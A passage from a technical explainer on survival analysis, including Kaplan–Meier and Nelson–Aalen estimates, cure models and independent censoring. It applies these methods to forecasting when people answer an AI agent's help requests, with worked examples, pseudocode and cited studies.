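| 2 minutes | 10% | 1% to 53% |
| 4 minutes | 20% | 5% to 59% |
| 7 minutes | 31% | 11% to 70% |
| 12 minutes | 45% | 19% to 81% |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 31% to 94% |

The median is even less certain. The interval includes 50% at every reply time in the log, so the true median could be as short as 2 minutes or longer than any wait in the log. The 47% chance of a reply after ten minutes of silence has an interval of 14% to 93%, which includes the 31% for the first ten minutes.

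Ten requests are therefore enough to demonstrate the method but too few for a useful forecast. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests. If a longer log had the same pattern, the agent would need about 140 requests to estimate the chance of an answer within 20 minutes to within 10 percentage points. With 1,000 requests, the interval would be roughly 60% to 67%.

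Timeouts also make a log less informative than a fully observed log of the same length. Kaplan and Meier measured this loss with an effective sample size, the number of fully observed cases that would give the same standard error. For the ten-request log, the effective sample size is 10 at minute 4, before any timeout, and 6.5 at minute 20.

### The right-hand end of the curve

The last reply adds 1/6, or about 0.167, to Greenwood's sum of 0.265. This is 63% of the total, because only three requests were left in the risk set. If request 8 had timed out at 20 minutes instead of getting a reply, the forecast for 20 minutes would be 45%, not 63%. The right-hand end of a survival curve often depends on a few cases, even when the log is long, so an agent should store the size of the risk set with each forecast.

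Greenwood's formula partly hides the problem. Its result changes only when a reply arrives, so the standard error is the same at 29 minutes as at 20. It would be the same even if request 9 had timed out at 21 minutes, leaving only one request under observation. *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (Fay, Mateja and Grieco, 2026) notes that the formula also tends to underestimate the true variance, and describes adjusted versions by the statistician Borkowf whose estimates can increase as cases drop out between events.

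Greenwood's formula fails when there are no replies. Suppose a new colleague has left three requests unanswered for 20 minutes each. Then S(20) is 1 and Greenwood's sum is 0, as if it were certain that this person never answers within 20 minutes. Fay and colleagues found the same fault in data from a vaccine experiment on catfish, where all 20 fish in one group survived and all 20 in another died. The standard method gave an interval for the difference in survival from exactly 1 to exactly 1.

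Fay and colleagues recommend the beta product confidence procedure, which builds its intervals without assuming a large sample. When no timeout cuts a wait short, it gives the standard exact interval for a proportion. For the new colleague, who left three requests unanswered, it puts the chance of a reply within 20 minutes between 0% and 71%, which is reasonable with so little data. The procedure is cautious, so its intervals can be wider than necessary. Fay and colleagues cite earlier simulations that compared two groups of 50 or 100 cases with moderate to heavy censoring. The log-log method missed the true value on one side almost 10% of the time and the beta product method less than 1%, when the target was 2.5%.

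Each of these intervals applies to one waiting time chosen in advance. An agent that searches the whole curve for the best timeout has many more chances to be misled. In a simulation with 200 cases in *Confidence bands in survival analysis*, the 95% limits contained the entire true curve in only 38.8% of runs. Covering the whole curve at once requires a wider band.

### Replies and timeouts at the same moment

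Two replies after the same wait share one factor. If two of seven open requests get replies at minute 7, the factor is 5/7. If the replies came a moment apart, there would be two factors with the same product, since 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/7.

When a reply and a timeout occur at the same time, Kaplan and Meier treat the reply as coming slightly earlier, so the timed-out request still counts in the risk set. If request 5 had timed out at 12 minutes instead of 10, the risk set for the reply at 12 would contain six requests, and S(12) would be 0.686 × 5/6 = 0.571 instead of 0.549. This rule suits software that checks for a reply before closing a request, because the agent then knows that request 5 had received no reply by minute 12.

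The rule works less well if the log rounds times down to whole minutes. A timeout after 12 minutes and 5 seconds and a reply after 12 minutes and 50 seconds both become 12 minutes, so the rule counts the timed-out request in the risk set for that reply, even though it had already left. Recording times to the second or millisecond avoids most of these cases.

Even when times are recorded precisely, later arithmetic can make equal times unequal. In *Roundoff error and Tied Times*, Therneau (2016) converted 40 intervals from days to years. The intervals had only four different lengths in days, but rounding errors made the computer count eight in years. An error like this could place a 600-second timeout just before a reply at 600 seconds, which would remove the timed-out request from the risk set too early. An agent can avoid the error by storing waits as whole numbers of milliseconds.

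### The Nelson–Aalen estimate

The same counts give an estimate of the total hazard accumulated by time t, called the Nelson–Aalen estimate. It adds the shares answered instead of multiplying the shares left unanswered:

H(t) = Σ dⱼ/nⱼ, over all reply times tⱼ ≤ t.

For the ten-request log, the Nelson–Aalen estimate is H(20) = 1/10 + 1/9 + 1/7 + 1/5 + 1/3 = 0.887. Since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), the estimated survival probability is exp(−0.887) = 0.412, which gives a 59% chance of a reply within 20 minutes, compared with 63% from Kaplan–Meier. The Nelson–Aalen method never gives a higher chance of a reply than Kaplan–Meier, and the two are almost equal when the replies at each time are only a small fraction of the risk set.

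Tied replies do affect this estimate. Therneau (2024), in *Further documentation on code and methods in the survival package*, gives the example of three events among ten cases. They add 3/10 = 0.300 to the total if they happen together, and 1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 = 0.336 if they happen one after another. Software that uses the second figure for tied times treats the events as having happened at different times that the clock was too coarse to distinguish.

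H(t) is mainly used to show how the hazard changes during the wait. Its plot is a straight line if the hazard is constant, as when someone checks for messages at random moments, and it flattens if replies become rarer as the silence continues. In the ten-request log, H(t) rises by 0.354 in the first 10 minutes and by 0.533 in the next 10. The average hazard therefore rises from 0.035 to 0.053 per minute, although the second figure comes from only two replies.

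### Updating the curve as requests close

An agent can update the curve by storing two counts for each length of wait, one of replies and one of waits cut short. A request that closes after 15 minutes changes the risk set at every reply time up to 15 minutes, so the simplest method is to rebuild the whole curve from these counts.

```
when a request closes after a wait of w:
    if a person replied:
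        replies[w] = replies[w] + 1
    else if it timed out:
        cut_short[w] = cut_short[w] + 1

to build the curve:
    cut = copy of cut_short
    for each request still open:
        w = time now - time sent
        cut[w] = cut[w] + 1

    n = total of all counts in replies and cut
    S = 1, H = 0, G = 0

    for each wait t with a count, shortest first:
        d = replies[t]
        if d > 0:
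            S = S * (1 - d/n)
            H = H + d/n
            if d < n:
                G = G + d/(n * (n - d))
                error = S * sqrt(G)
            else:
                error = unknown
            store t, n, S, H, error
        n = n - d - cut[t]

    store the longest wait as t_max

to forecast a reply in the next u minutes after s minutes of silence:
    if s + u > t_max or S(s) = 0:
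        return "unknown"
    return 1 - S(s + u)/S(s)
```

When replies and timeouts have the same waiting time, the code processes the replies before subtracting the timeouts from n, following Kaplan and Meier's rule for ties. It does not forecast beyond the longest wait in the log.

The loop over open requests keeps the agent from overestimating the chance of a reply. Suppose an agent with no timeout sent ten requests an hour ago, got five replies within 10 minutes and is still waiting for the other five. If it used only closed requests, it would count just the five quick replies and forecast a 100% chance of a reply within 10 minutes. Counting each open request as a wait cut short at its current length gives the correct forecast of 50%.

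### What the estimate assumes

The calculation relies on independent censoring, the assumption that requests cut off at time t were as likely to be answered later as those left open. Efron's weighting applies this assumption by moving the weight of each timed-out request to the requests that stayed open. Kaplan and Meier warned that the assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". It fails, for instance, if an agent gives up early on questions it expects people to ignore.

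The estimate also uses one survival function for all the requests. If the log mixes two people, one quick to answer and one slow, the curve describes a request sent to one of them at random, in the same proportions as in the log. It understates the chance that the quick person will answer by a given time and overstates it for the slow one. If those proportions changed, the curve would be wrong for the agent's requests overall, even if both people kept answering at the same speed.

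Greenwood's formula also assumes that the requests are independent. If an agent sends five questions while its user is in a meeting, all five may time out for the same reason, and together they provide little more evidence than one. The curve may still be about right, but the interval will be too narrow. Therneau describes a medical study in which patients had an average of 48 blood-sugar events. Accounting for the similarity of events within a patient made the standard error 4.4 times as large. For help requests, the analyst can group those sent to the same person on the same day and calculate the standard error from the variation between groups.

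## What the record cannot show beyond the longest timeout

Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 requests from an agent that stops listening after 30 minutes. Their logs are identical, with 620 replies at the same waiting times and 380 timeouts. In one team, people answer the other 380 requests by evening, but the agent never sees those answers. In the other team, nobody ever answers the requests that timed out.

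No calculation on the logs can separate the two teams. The probability of a log depends on the survival function S(t) only up to the longest wait. A reply at 8 minutes contributes the chance of a reply at that time, and a timeout at 30 minutes contributes S(30). Two survival functions that agree up to 30 minutes therefore give any particular log the same probability, even if they differ later. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values fit all possible data equally well. The share of requests that ever get an answer is non-identifiable here, because it is 100% in the slow team and 62% in the silent one.

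With a million requests, we could estimate S(30) almost exactly, but everything after 30 minutes would remain unknown. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) analyses the same problem for shops deciding how much stock to order. A shop that sells out learns only that demand was at least as large as its stock. If it has never stocked enough to meet the highest possible demand, more sales records cannot rule out costly errors. In the paper's calculations, orders based on the Kaplan–Meier curve stopped improving after tens of records.

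Forecasts for waits of up to 30 minutes are unaffected. The gap matters when the agent has to decide whether to leave a question open overnight, ask someone else or give up. Without further assumptions, the log gives only a range for the chance of an eventual reply. After s minutes of silence, with a longest observed wait of τ minutes, the range is

1 − S(τ)/S(s) to 1.

In the ten-request log, a request still unanswered after 10 minutes has a 47% to 100% chance of ever getting a reply.

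### Slow replies and replies that never come

The mixture model separates requests that are waiting for a slow reply from those that will never get one:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₀(t).

Here p is the share of requests that would eventually get a reply, so 1 − p is the share that never would. S₀(t), the share of eventual replies that take longer than t minutes, falls from 1 to 0 as t grows, so S(t) levels off at 1 − p. Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because some patients never relapse however long the study lasts.

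Suppose that p is 80% and that eventual replies arrive at a constant rate, with an average delay of 20 minutes. Then S₀(t) = exp(−t/20). The chance that a request still unanswered at time t will ever get a reply is

p × S₀(t) / S(t).

The chance that an open request will ever get a reply is 80% when the agent sends it, 47% after 30 minutes and 17% after an hour. The hazard for all open requests also falls, from 0.040 per minute at the start to 0.024 after 30 minutes and 0.008 after an hour. It falls because requests that will never get a reply make up a growing share of the open requests, not because anyone in this example slows down.

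Different values of p can produce the same curve up to the longest timeout, so the model doesn't solve the problem of the two teams. In the ten-request log, S(30) is 0.366, so any p from 63% to 100% fits.

| Assumed p | Eventual replies that take over 30 minutes | Chance of a reply after 30 minutes of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 21% | 45% |
| 100% | 37% | 100% |

### Estimating the never-answered share

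The simplest estimate of the share of requests that will never be answered is the height of the Kaplan–Meier curve at its right-hand end. As the log grows, this estimate approaches the true share only if no eventual reply can take longer than the longest possible period of observation, a condition statisticians call sufficient follow-up. Maller and Zhou proved this in 1992, and *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) restates their theorem.

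If the follow-up is too short, the end of the curve is too high by p × S₀(τ), the share of requests whose replies are still to come. In the example with an average delay of 20 minutes, the curve is at 38% after 30 minutes, although only 20% of requests are never answered.

Exponential delays never satisfy the condition exactly, because they have no upper limit. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, use a looser condition, under which follow-up is "practically" sufficient if an event after the end of the study is very unlikely. In the same example, 5% of eventual replies take over an hour and 1% take over 92 minutes, so an agent willing to miss 1% of them could stop listening at that point. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) develops this kind of calculation,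 using a fitted S₀(t) to estimate how much follow-up a study needs. The estimate depends on the shape chosen for S₀(t), including the part that nobody has observed.

The curve can be flat at the end even if some of the remaining requests would still get a reply. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging the flat end by eye can lead to overestimates of the never-answered share. In the ten-request log, only two requests were open during the flat last ten minutes. Even if the hazard had been 0.15 per minute, almost three times the average for the previous ten minutes, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no reply. If 200 requests had stayed open and silent for those ten minutes, the same reasoning would put the hazard below about 0.0015 per minute.

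If the share of requests still unanswered stayed flat between minutes 20 and 30, that would be good evidence that replies are rare in that period, but we could infer little from it about the next morning. If people leave work at six and answer their remaining messages at nine the next day, the curve can stay flat for fifteen hours and then drop.

Maller and Zhou also proposed a formal test, which compares the flat end with the stretch just before it. Let L be the time between the last reply and the longest wait in the log. The analyst counts the replies in the L minutes leading up to the last reply, including the last reply itself. If there are N such replies in a log of n requests, the test declares the follow-up sufficient when

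(1 − N/n)^n < 0.05.

In the ten-request log, the last reply came at 20 minutes and the longest wait was 30, so L is 10. Two replies came after minute 10 and no later than minute 20, which gives 0.8^10, or 0.11. This is above the threshold, so the follow-up does not count as sufficient under the test. If request 9 had received a reply at 29 minutes, L would be 1 and the result would be 0.35, which is further above the threshold.

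The test can also declare follow-up sufficient too often when it is not, as *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) notes. In simulations in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023), the test's error rate was well above the intended level, especially with longer follow-up. The 2023 paper proposes a test that starts from the opposite assumption, that follow-up was sufficient, and rejects it if the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve differs too much from an extrapolation. A small log will rarely lead to a rejection, so passing this test is weak evidence that follow-up was sufficient.

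Different responders may also need different amounts of follow-up. An hour may be enough for someone who answers at once or not at all, but too short for someone who reads messages twice a day. Yuen and colleagues found that requiring every group to pass a separate test for sufficient follow-up is too strict, and developed a less conservative test. Their method assumes that, late in the wait, replies never become more frequent as time passes. Replies that stop overnight and resume in the morning would break this assumption.

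### How much the answer depends on the assumed tail

An analyst can get a single figure for p from a short log by choosing a mathematical shape for S₀(t) and extending it past the last timeout. The figure may then come almost entirely from the choice of shape. The table compares two models:

- The plateau model is the earlier example, with a never-answered share of 20% and an average delay of 20 minutes for the rest.
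- The long-tail model has no never-answered requests, but some replies take many hours. Its formula is S(t) = (48/(48 + t))².

| Minutes after sending | Still unanswered, plateau model | Still unanswered, long-tail model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 20 | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 37.9% |
| 60 | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| 240 | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Up to 30 minutes, the two curves differ by at most about 0.4 percentage points. An agent would need about 60,000 requests to measure S(20) that precisely. After 30 minutes of silence, the plateau model gives a 47% chance of a reply by the four-hour mark, and the long-tail model gives 93%. With enough data, the agent could reject one of these two formulas, but other curves with different tails would still match the log exactly.

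Using a standard formula can also rule out, without the analyst noticing, the possibility that some requests are never answered. *Modelling time-lagged conversion rates*, a guide for the Python survival-analysis library lifelines, fits a log-logistic curve to data that level off. The curve fits badly and would eventually approach zero, implying that every case has the event in the end. The guide then builds a custom model that can level off.

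### Delayed purchases in advertising

Advertisers face the same problem because a person who clicks an advertisement may buy the product later, which is called a conversion. According to *Display advertising* (2017), the delay can range from a few milliseconds to months, so a click with no purchase yet may still lead to one. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of conversions came within an hour and about 13% took more than two weeks.

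Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) handled these delays with a mixture model. One part gives the chance p that a click ever leads to a conversion, and the other assumes that the delay is exponential with rate λ. Both depend on the advertisement and the user. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model, has one kind of factor for clicks that have converted and another for clicks that have not:

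| Status of the click | Factor in the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Converted after a delay d | p × λ × exp(−λd) |
| Not converted after time e | (1 − p) + p × exp(−λe) |

The second factor is S(t) from the mixture model. It covers both users who will never buy and those who have not bought yet. Fitting the model means choosing p and λ to maximize the product of all the factors.

*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) describes a way to fit this kind of model by alternating between two steps. Applied to help requests, the method first uses the current estimates to calculate the chance that each silent request will still get a reply. In the plateau model, a request silent for 30 minutes counts as 0.47 of an eventual reply and 0.53 of a never-answered request. After an hour, the weights are 0.17 and 0.83. The method then re-estimates p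 and the delays with these weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Yoshikawa and Imai developed their model because real delays are often periodic rather than exponential. It places a series of points along the time axis and estimates the hazard around each one from the data. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead divides delays into days, with a final slot for anything beyond a chosen limit. It treats these late conversions as noise because the researchers expected few of them. Both methods avoid the exponential assumption, but neither gives information about delays longer than the observation period.

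In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) used about 16 million clicks from Criteo to measure how much more an advertiser learns from a longer observation window about whether a click will eventually lead to a conversion. Before any observation, the uncertainty about a click's outcome was about 0.53 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Knowing whether a conversion had happened within 12 hours removed 0.24 nats, or 45% of the uncertainty. A 30-day window removed 0.52 nats, or 98%.

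The 98% partly reflects how the data were collected. The longest recorded delay is 30 days, so a purchase on day 31 would count as no purchase. The 12-hour figure is more informative because it shows that a short window left more than half of the uncertainty unresolved. An agent with late replies in its log could do the same calculation for its own timeout.

### Separating whether a reply comes from how fast

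Only AI agents post on the social network Moltbook, so its repliers are not people, but its data clearly illustrate the two parts of the mixture model. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) examines 223,316 comments from the network's first week. Only 9.6% received a direct reply. The median reply took 4.55 seconds, and 98% of replies arrived within five minutes.

Multiplying the two parts gives the chance of a reply within five minutes, 9.6% × 98%, or about 9.4%. If every reply had been instant, it would have been only 0.2 percentage points higher. An agent facing a similar pattern would gain little from longer timeouts and would do better to ask someone else or make its requests more noticeable.

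Eziz separately estimated that 9.8% of comments received a reply within an hour. This is higher than the overall 9.6% because the calculation leaves out unanswered comments that were observed for less than an hour. The small rise from 9.4% at five minutes suggests that the curve had nearly levelled off. The archive covers only a week and has a gap of almost 42 hours in its comments, so it can't show how many replies came much later.

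Eziz also fitted a simple curve in which the hazard falls exponentially with time. It predicted that 9.9% of comments would get a reply, close to the observed 9.6%, but it predicted a median delay of 40 seconds instead of 4.55 seconds. So a model can accurately estimate how many requests get a reply and still be wrong about the delays.

### Listening after the timeout

The direct way to learn about slow replies is to observe requests for longer, which an agent can do without sitting idle. It can stop waiting after 30 minutes, continue with other work or choose a safe fallback, and still record a reply that arrives eight hours later.

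If the agent records replies for 24 hours after each request, and logs requests that get no reply as unanswered for that whole period, its curve can extend to 24 hours even though it never waited more than 30 minutes before timing out.

If an agent keeps listening for replies after a timeout, people may spend time answering questions that no longer matter, which could make them less willing to answer the next one. If a late reply grants permission for an action, the agent should check that circumstances have not changed before acting on it.

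Late replies can also mislead about what would have happened if the agent had kept waiting. A responder who sees that a request has expired or that the agent has moved on may not bother to answer. The late part of the curve then understates the chance of a reply to a request that is still open. The log should record what the responder could see after the timeout.

A record that stops at a timeout can miss many people who were only slow to reply. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov, in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, studied 70,662 chats at a food delivery company that closed conversations when customers went quiet. The system could not distinguish customers who had left from those who were slow to type. Some customers came back within an hour and complained that the chat had timed out. The researchers matched 96 of these cases by hand to the conversations that had closed too early. Using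 a statistical method for data with only a few confirmed examples, they estimated that the system had closed about 19% of all chats prematurely.

The system closed 27% of the chats automatically, so the estimate implies that about 70% of automatic closures came too early. This figure is rough because it is based on few confirmed cases. The researchers could find those cases only because some customers returned.

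### Leaving a random few requests open longer

Sometimes an agent can't receive an answer after it stops waiting, for example because the question disappears when the timer runs out. It can then give a much longer timeout to a small, random share of requests.

Suppose the agent sends 1,000 requests and leaves 50 of them, chosen at random, open for up to eight hours. About 19 of the 50 will still be unanswered after 30 minutes. The plateau model predicts that about nine of these will get a reply within the eight hours, while the long-tail model predicts 18 or 19. If nine replies came, the 95% interval for the chance of a late reply would be wide, at about 24% to 71%, but it would exclude the 98% predicted by the long-tail model. The 19 requests would then distinguish the two models much better than tens of thousands of requests with a 30-minute timeout could.

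The Kaplan–Meier calculation needs no change, but the late part of the curve is much less certain than the early part because each of the 19 represents about 20 silent requests.

If the agent sat idle through every long wait, the experiment would add about one to five minutes to the average wait across all 1,000 requests, depending on which model was right. If it could do other work, the delay would be smaller.

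Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated the value of this kind of exploration for shops. They measured regret, which is how much more a decision costs than the best decision by someone who knew the true pattern of demand. With 50 records, replacing one cut-off record with one where the shop had ordered enough to see all the demand reduced worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduced it by about 61%. Their model sets an upper limit on demand, so a large enough order is sure to reveal all of it, but reply times have no known upper limit, and even an eight-hour wait may miss some replies.

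Gaikwad obtained a related result for predictions from delayed outcomes. If a fraction q of n outcomes arrives within the window, revealing B more at random raises the effective sample size from roughly n × q to n × q + B. The proof assumes the learner already knows how silence relates to the eventual outcome, but an agent with a short log doesn't. In Gaikwad's experiments, revealing cases that were both hard to predict and likely to miss the window was more efficient than choosing at random. For estimating a survival curve, a random choice is safer because it keeps the timeouts unrelated to how fast people reply.

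### Choosing timeouts so as to learn

An agent that uses its own log to set timeouts can get stuck with timeouts that are too short, because the log leaves out the late replies that would justify longer ones. The office robot could get stuck in a similar way when choosing whom to ask.

In *Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator*, Huh, Levi and colleagues (2011) studied a shop that repeatedly updates a Kaplan–Meier curve of demand and uses it to set the next order. They proved that the orders converge to the best level when demand comes in whole units. To their knowledge, this was the first use of the estimator in an algorithm that adapts its own decisions.

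Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues (2012), in *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem*, extended the idea to several places at once. Dark pools are stock exchanges that do not show how many shares other traders want. A trader with a large order divides it among several pools. If a pool buys all 500 shares sent to it, the trader learns only that it would have taken at least 500. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

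1. For each pool, estimate the chance that it would take at least one share, at least two shares, and so on.
2. Divide the order one share at a time, always choosing the pool where the next share has the best estimated chance of selling.
3. Send the shares and record how many each pool takes. If a pool takes everything, mark the record as censored.
4. Recalculate each pool's curve with the Kaplan–Meier estimate.
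5. For each pool, find the largest quantity for which there are enough observations to trust the curve.
6. Assume that one more share beyond that quantity is as likely to sell as the last trusted one, then return to step 2.

Step 6 makes the algorithm explore. When a pool still looks promising at the largest order size the trader has enough data on, the algorithm tries a slightly larger order there and learns whether the assumption was right. Ganchev and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, the algorithm almost always divides the order nearly optimally.

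For an order of up to 30 shares, an error of at most one share and a 5% chance of failure, the proof's formula requires about 817,000 observations before the algorithm treats the curve as reliable for even a single share. The experiments instead used a fitted model without this rule.

The data came from four dark pools and 12 stocks, and 84% of orders sold no shares. The best model had one parameter for the chance of selling nothing and a long-tailed curve for orders that sold some, much like the never-answered share and S₀(t). It gave the best predictions for 28 of the 48 combinations of pool and stock. The Kaplan–Meier curves fitted the training data best but predicted new orders much less well, because there was too little data for such a flexible method.

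In simulations, the learning algorithm came close to the best possible results. A simpler method, which increased a pool's weight after any sale, sometimes got worse with experience. The simulator used the same type of model as the learning algorithm, which gave the algorithm an advantage.

To use this approach for help requests, an agent would replace shares with minutes of waiting. It would also have to change the optimistic step, because a censored record means that a pool filled the whole order but that a responder didn't reply in time. The agent could assume that the hazard stays the same just after the last well-observed minute. Suppose the hazard is 0.04 per minute between minutes 25 and 30, and few requests have been open for longer. If no reply had come by minute 30, the agent would assume an 18% chance of one by minute 35. If that justified the wait, it would try 35-minute timeouts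 until it had enough data to replace the assumption.

Extending the timeout in small steps can miss later replies if replies come in separate bursts. An agent that adds five minutes at a time may reach the end of the working day, see no more replies and stop extending, without discovering that people answer the next morning. A few random long waits would reveal those replies.

Vernade and colleagues studied how to choose among several options when conversions can arrive late and the learner stops watching for a conversion m steps after each attempt. They estimate the conversion rate by dividing the number of observed conversions by a weighted count of attempts, where each attempt's weight is the chance that an eventual conversion would have arrived by now.

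Suppose an agent waited up to 30 minutes for replies to 100 requests and up to 10 minutes for replies to another 20, and received 68 replies in total. If reply delays are exponential with a mean of 20 minutes, 78% of eventual replies arrive within 30 minutes and 39% within 10. This reduces the request count from 120 to 100 × 0.78 + 20 × 0.39, or about 86, so the estimated share of requests ever answered is 68/86, or 79%. Dividing by all 120 requests would give only 57%.

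This correction works only if the agent already knows the distribution of delays. Vernade and colleagues assume that it does, reasoning that advertisers can learn it from historical data. An agent whose log ends at 30 minutes has no data on longer delays. If 62 out of 100 requests get a reply in that time, the estimate is 62% if no reply takes longer, about 80% under the plateau model and 100% under the long-tail model.

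The estimate can still help the agent decide whom to ask. If two people have the same distribution of delays, an error in that distribution changes both estimates by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Vernade and colleagues also proved that a shorter window makes it harder to learn which option is best. But if one person answers within minutes and the other usually answers the next morning, the agent can rank them in the wrong order with a 30-minute cut-off, however many requests it sends.

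## When the way a request ended carries information

The Kaplan–Meier estimate relies on independent censoring. An agent can easily break this assumption, because its reason for giving up on a request may also affect how soon a person would have answered.

### Independent censoring stated exactly

Take the requests that the agent stopped watching after s minutes without a reply. Censoring is independent if, for every later time t,

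P(T ≤ t | cut off at s) = P(T ≤ t | T > s).

The left side is the chance of a reply by time t among requests cut off at s, and the right side is the same chance among all requests still unanswered at s. If the two are equal, all we learn about the reply time from the cut-off is that no reply had come by s.

Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, showed that the Kaplan–Meier curve needs only that, at every waiting time, the hazard among requests under observation equals the hazard among all unanswered requests. This condition is slightly weaker than the formula above, because it can hold when the formula fails, provided the errors cancel. For example, they might cancel if requests cut off early would have been answered unusually late and requests cut off later would have been answered unusually promptly. The curve would then be right for a new request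 but could be wrong for one that has already been open for s minutes. An agent that updates its forecast during the wait therefore needs the formula to hold.

Sometimes the condition holds only among similar requests. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a cancer study in which survival and dropout rates both differ by tumour grade. If dropout is unrelated to survival within each grade, researchers can use the grade to correct for it. Terminology varies, but Lillelund and colleagues call censoring "random" when it is unrelated to the event overall and "independent" when it is unrelated within groups. They also reviewed 92 recent papers on survival analysis and found that they often didn't state the assumption.

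The table applies the condition to four ways a help request can end.

| Ending | Kaplan–Meier forecast | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every request times out after 30 minutes | Correct up to 30 minutes | None needed |
| The agent shortens the timeout because the matter is urgent | Too low, if people answer urgent requests faster | Use the urgency label, if some urgent requests stayed open longer |
| The agent withdraws the request because the person went offline | Too high | Use online status, if some requests stayed open after the person left |
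| Events make the request moot | Too high as a forecast of actual replies | Treat it as a competing ending |

A fixed timeout is harmless because it is the same for every request, so it cannot depend on how soon a reply would have come.

Medical researchers often don't know why a patient left a study, but an agent's designer can read the code that sets the timeouts. If that code uses only facts in the log, such as urgency and responder, censoring is independent of response time among requests with the same recorded facts. If a language model's output instead determines when the agent gives up, the log may not record everything in the conversation that affected that output.

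### Urgent requests with short timeouts

Suppose an agent sends 200 requests, half of them urgent. It waits only 5 minutes for answers to the urgent ones because it must act soon, and up to an hour for answers to the routine ones.

| | Urgent | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 100 | 100 |
| Replies within 5 minutes | 50 | 10 |
| Timeouts at 5 minutes | 50 | 0 |
| Observed replies from 5 to 60 minutes | 0 | 18 |
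| Replies within 60 minutes if all had stayed open | 95 | 28 |

The true chance of a reply within an hour is (95 + 28)/200, or 61.5%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 44%. After 5 minutes, 140 of the 200 requests, or 70%, were unanswered. Only the 90 routine requests among them stayed open after that, and 18 of those got a reply, which leaves 80% unanswered. The estimated chance of no reply within an hour is therefore 70% × 80% = 56%.

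The whole error comes from the 50 urgent timeouts. The estimate treats them like routine requests, which implies that 20% of them, or 10, would have had a reply in the next 55 minutes, when the true number is 45.

Separate curves for the two groups do not solve the problem, because the urgent curve stops at 5 minutes with half of the urgent requests unanswered. The routine curve correctly gives 28%, but the chance of a reply to an urgent request within an hour could be from 50% to 100%. The chance for all requests could therefore be from 39% to 64%.

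Separate curves would have worked if some urgent requests had stayed open. Suppose the agent had chosen 20 of the 100 at random and left them open for an hour. Ten would have had a reply within 5 minutes and nine more by the end of the hour. The urgent curve would fall to 50% at 5 minutes and then to a tenth of that, or 5%, which gives the correct 95% chance of a reply. Averaging this with 28% gives 61.5%. A single curve that ignored urgency would still give the wrong answer, 49%.

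Milder differences between groups matter less. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, tried many mixtures of groups and found large errors only when censoring was heavy and strongly related to the event rate. In one example, five equal groups had event rates in the ratio 1 to 5, and observation stopped early for about two-thirds of cases. Applied to help requests with a true reply chance of 80%, this example gives a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 69% if the agent gives up soonest on the fastest responders and 91% if it gives up soonest on the slowest.

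### Weighting the requests that stayed open

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights make the same correction without a separate curve for every group, which helps when many recorded facts affect the timeout. Each request still under observation gets a weight of

1 / (chance that the agent would still be watching a request of this kind).

In the version where 20 of the 100 urgent requests stay open, an urgent request's chance of staying open is 1/5 after the first 5 minutes, so each remaining one has a weight of 5. All routine requests stay open, so each has a weight of 1.

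| After 5 minutes | Urgent | Routine | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests still open | 10 | 90 | 10 × 5 + 90 = 140 |
| Replies by 60 minutes | 9 | 18 | 9 × 5 + 18 = 63 |

The weighted total of 140 equals the number of requests unanswered at 5 minutes, before any timed out. After another 55 minutes, 77/140, or 55%, are still unanswered. Then 70% × 55% = 38.5%, so the chance of a reply is again 61.5%.

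Efron describes the ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate as passing a timed-out request's weight to all requests with longer waits. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) describes the weighted version as passing that weight only to similar cases, so the weights must depend on urgency. Of the 140 requests unanswered at 5 minutes, 100 stayed open. An analyst who ignored urgency would give each of those 100 a weight of 1.4 and again get the wrong answer of 49%.

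*Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) lists two conditions for the weighted estimate. Censoring must be independent of the event time among cases with the same covariates, and every kind of case must have some chance of staying under observation, which is called overlap. Overlap fails if every urgent request times out at 5 minutes, because the chance of staying open longer is zero and the weight would be 1/0.

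Weights are also unreliable when there is little overlap. If the agent left only two urgent requests open, one would probably get a reply within 5 minutes, and the other would have a weight of 50. The estimate would be 64% if that second request got a reply within the hour and 39% if it didn't. The log would be hardly more informative than if the agent had left no urgent requests open.

Tenkorang, Duah and Nyarko (2026), in *Limited Follow Up Overlap in Causal Survival Analysis*, analyse this problem for comparisons between medical treatments. They constructed a case in which every patient has some chance of being followed to the end, yet no standard estimator has a finite variance in large samples. They give less weight to kinds of patients whom researchers rarely follow for long, which makes the result more stable but changes the population it describes. A forecast for help requests made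 this way would apply mainly to routine ones. Tenkorang and colleagues say that their method does not help when follow-up is entirely absent, as it is for the urgent requests here.

### Withdrawals when the person goes offline

A person who has just gone offline is less likely to answer soon than someone who is still online. If the agent withdraws requests when people go offline, the remaining requests are mostly with people who are online, so the Kaplan–Meier forecast is too high.

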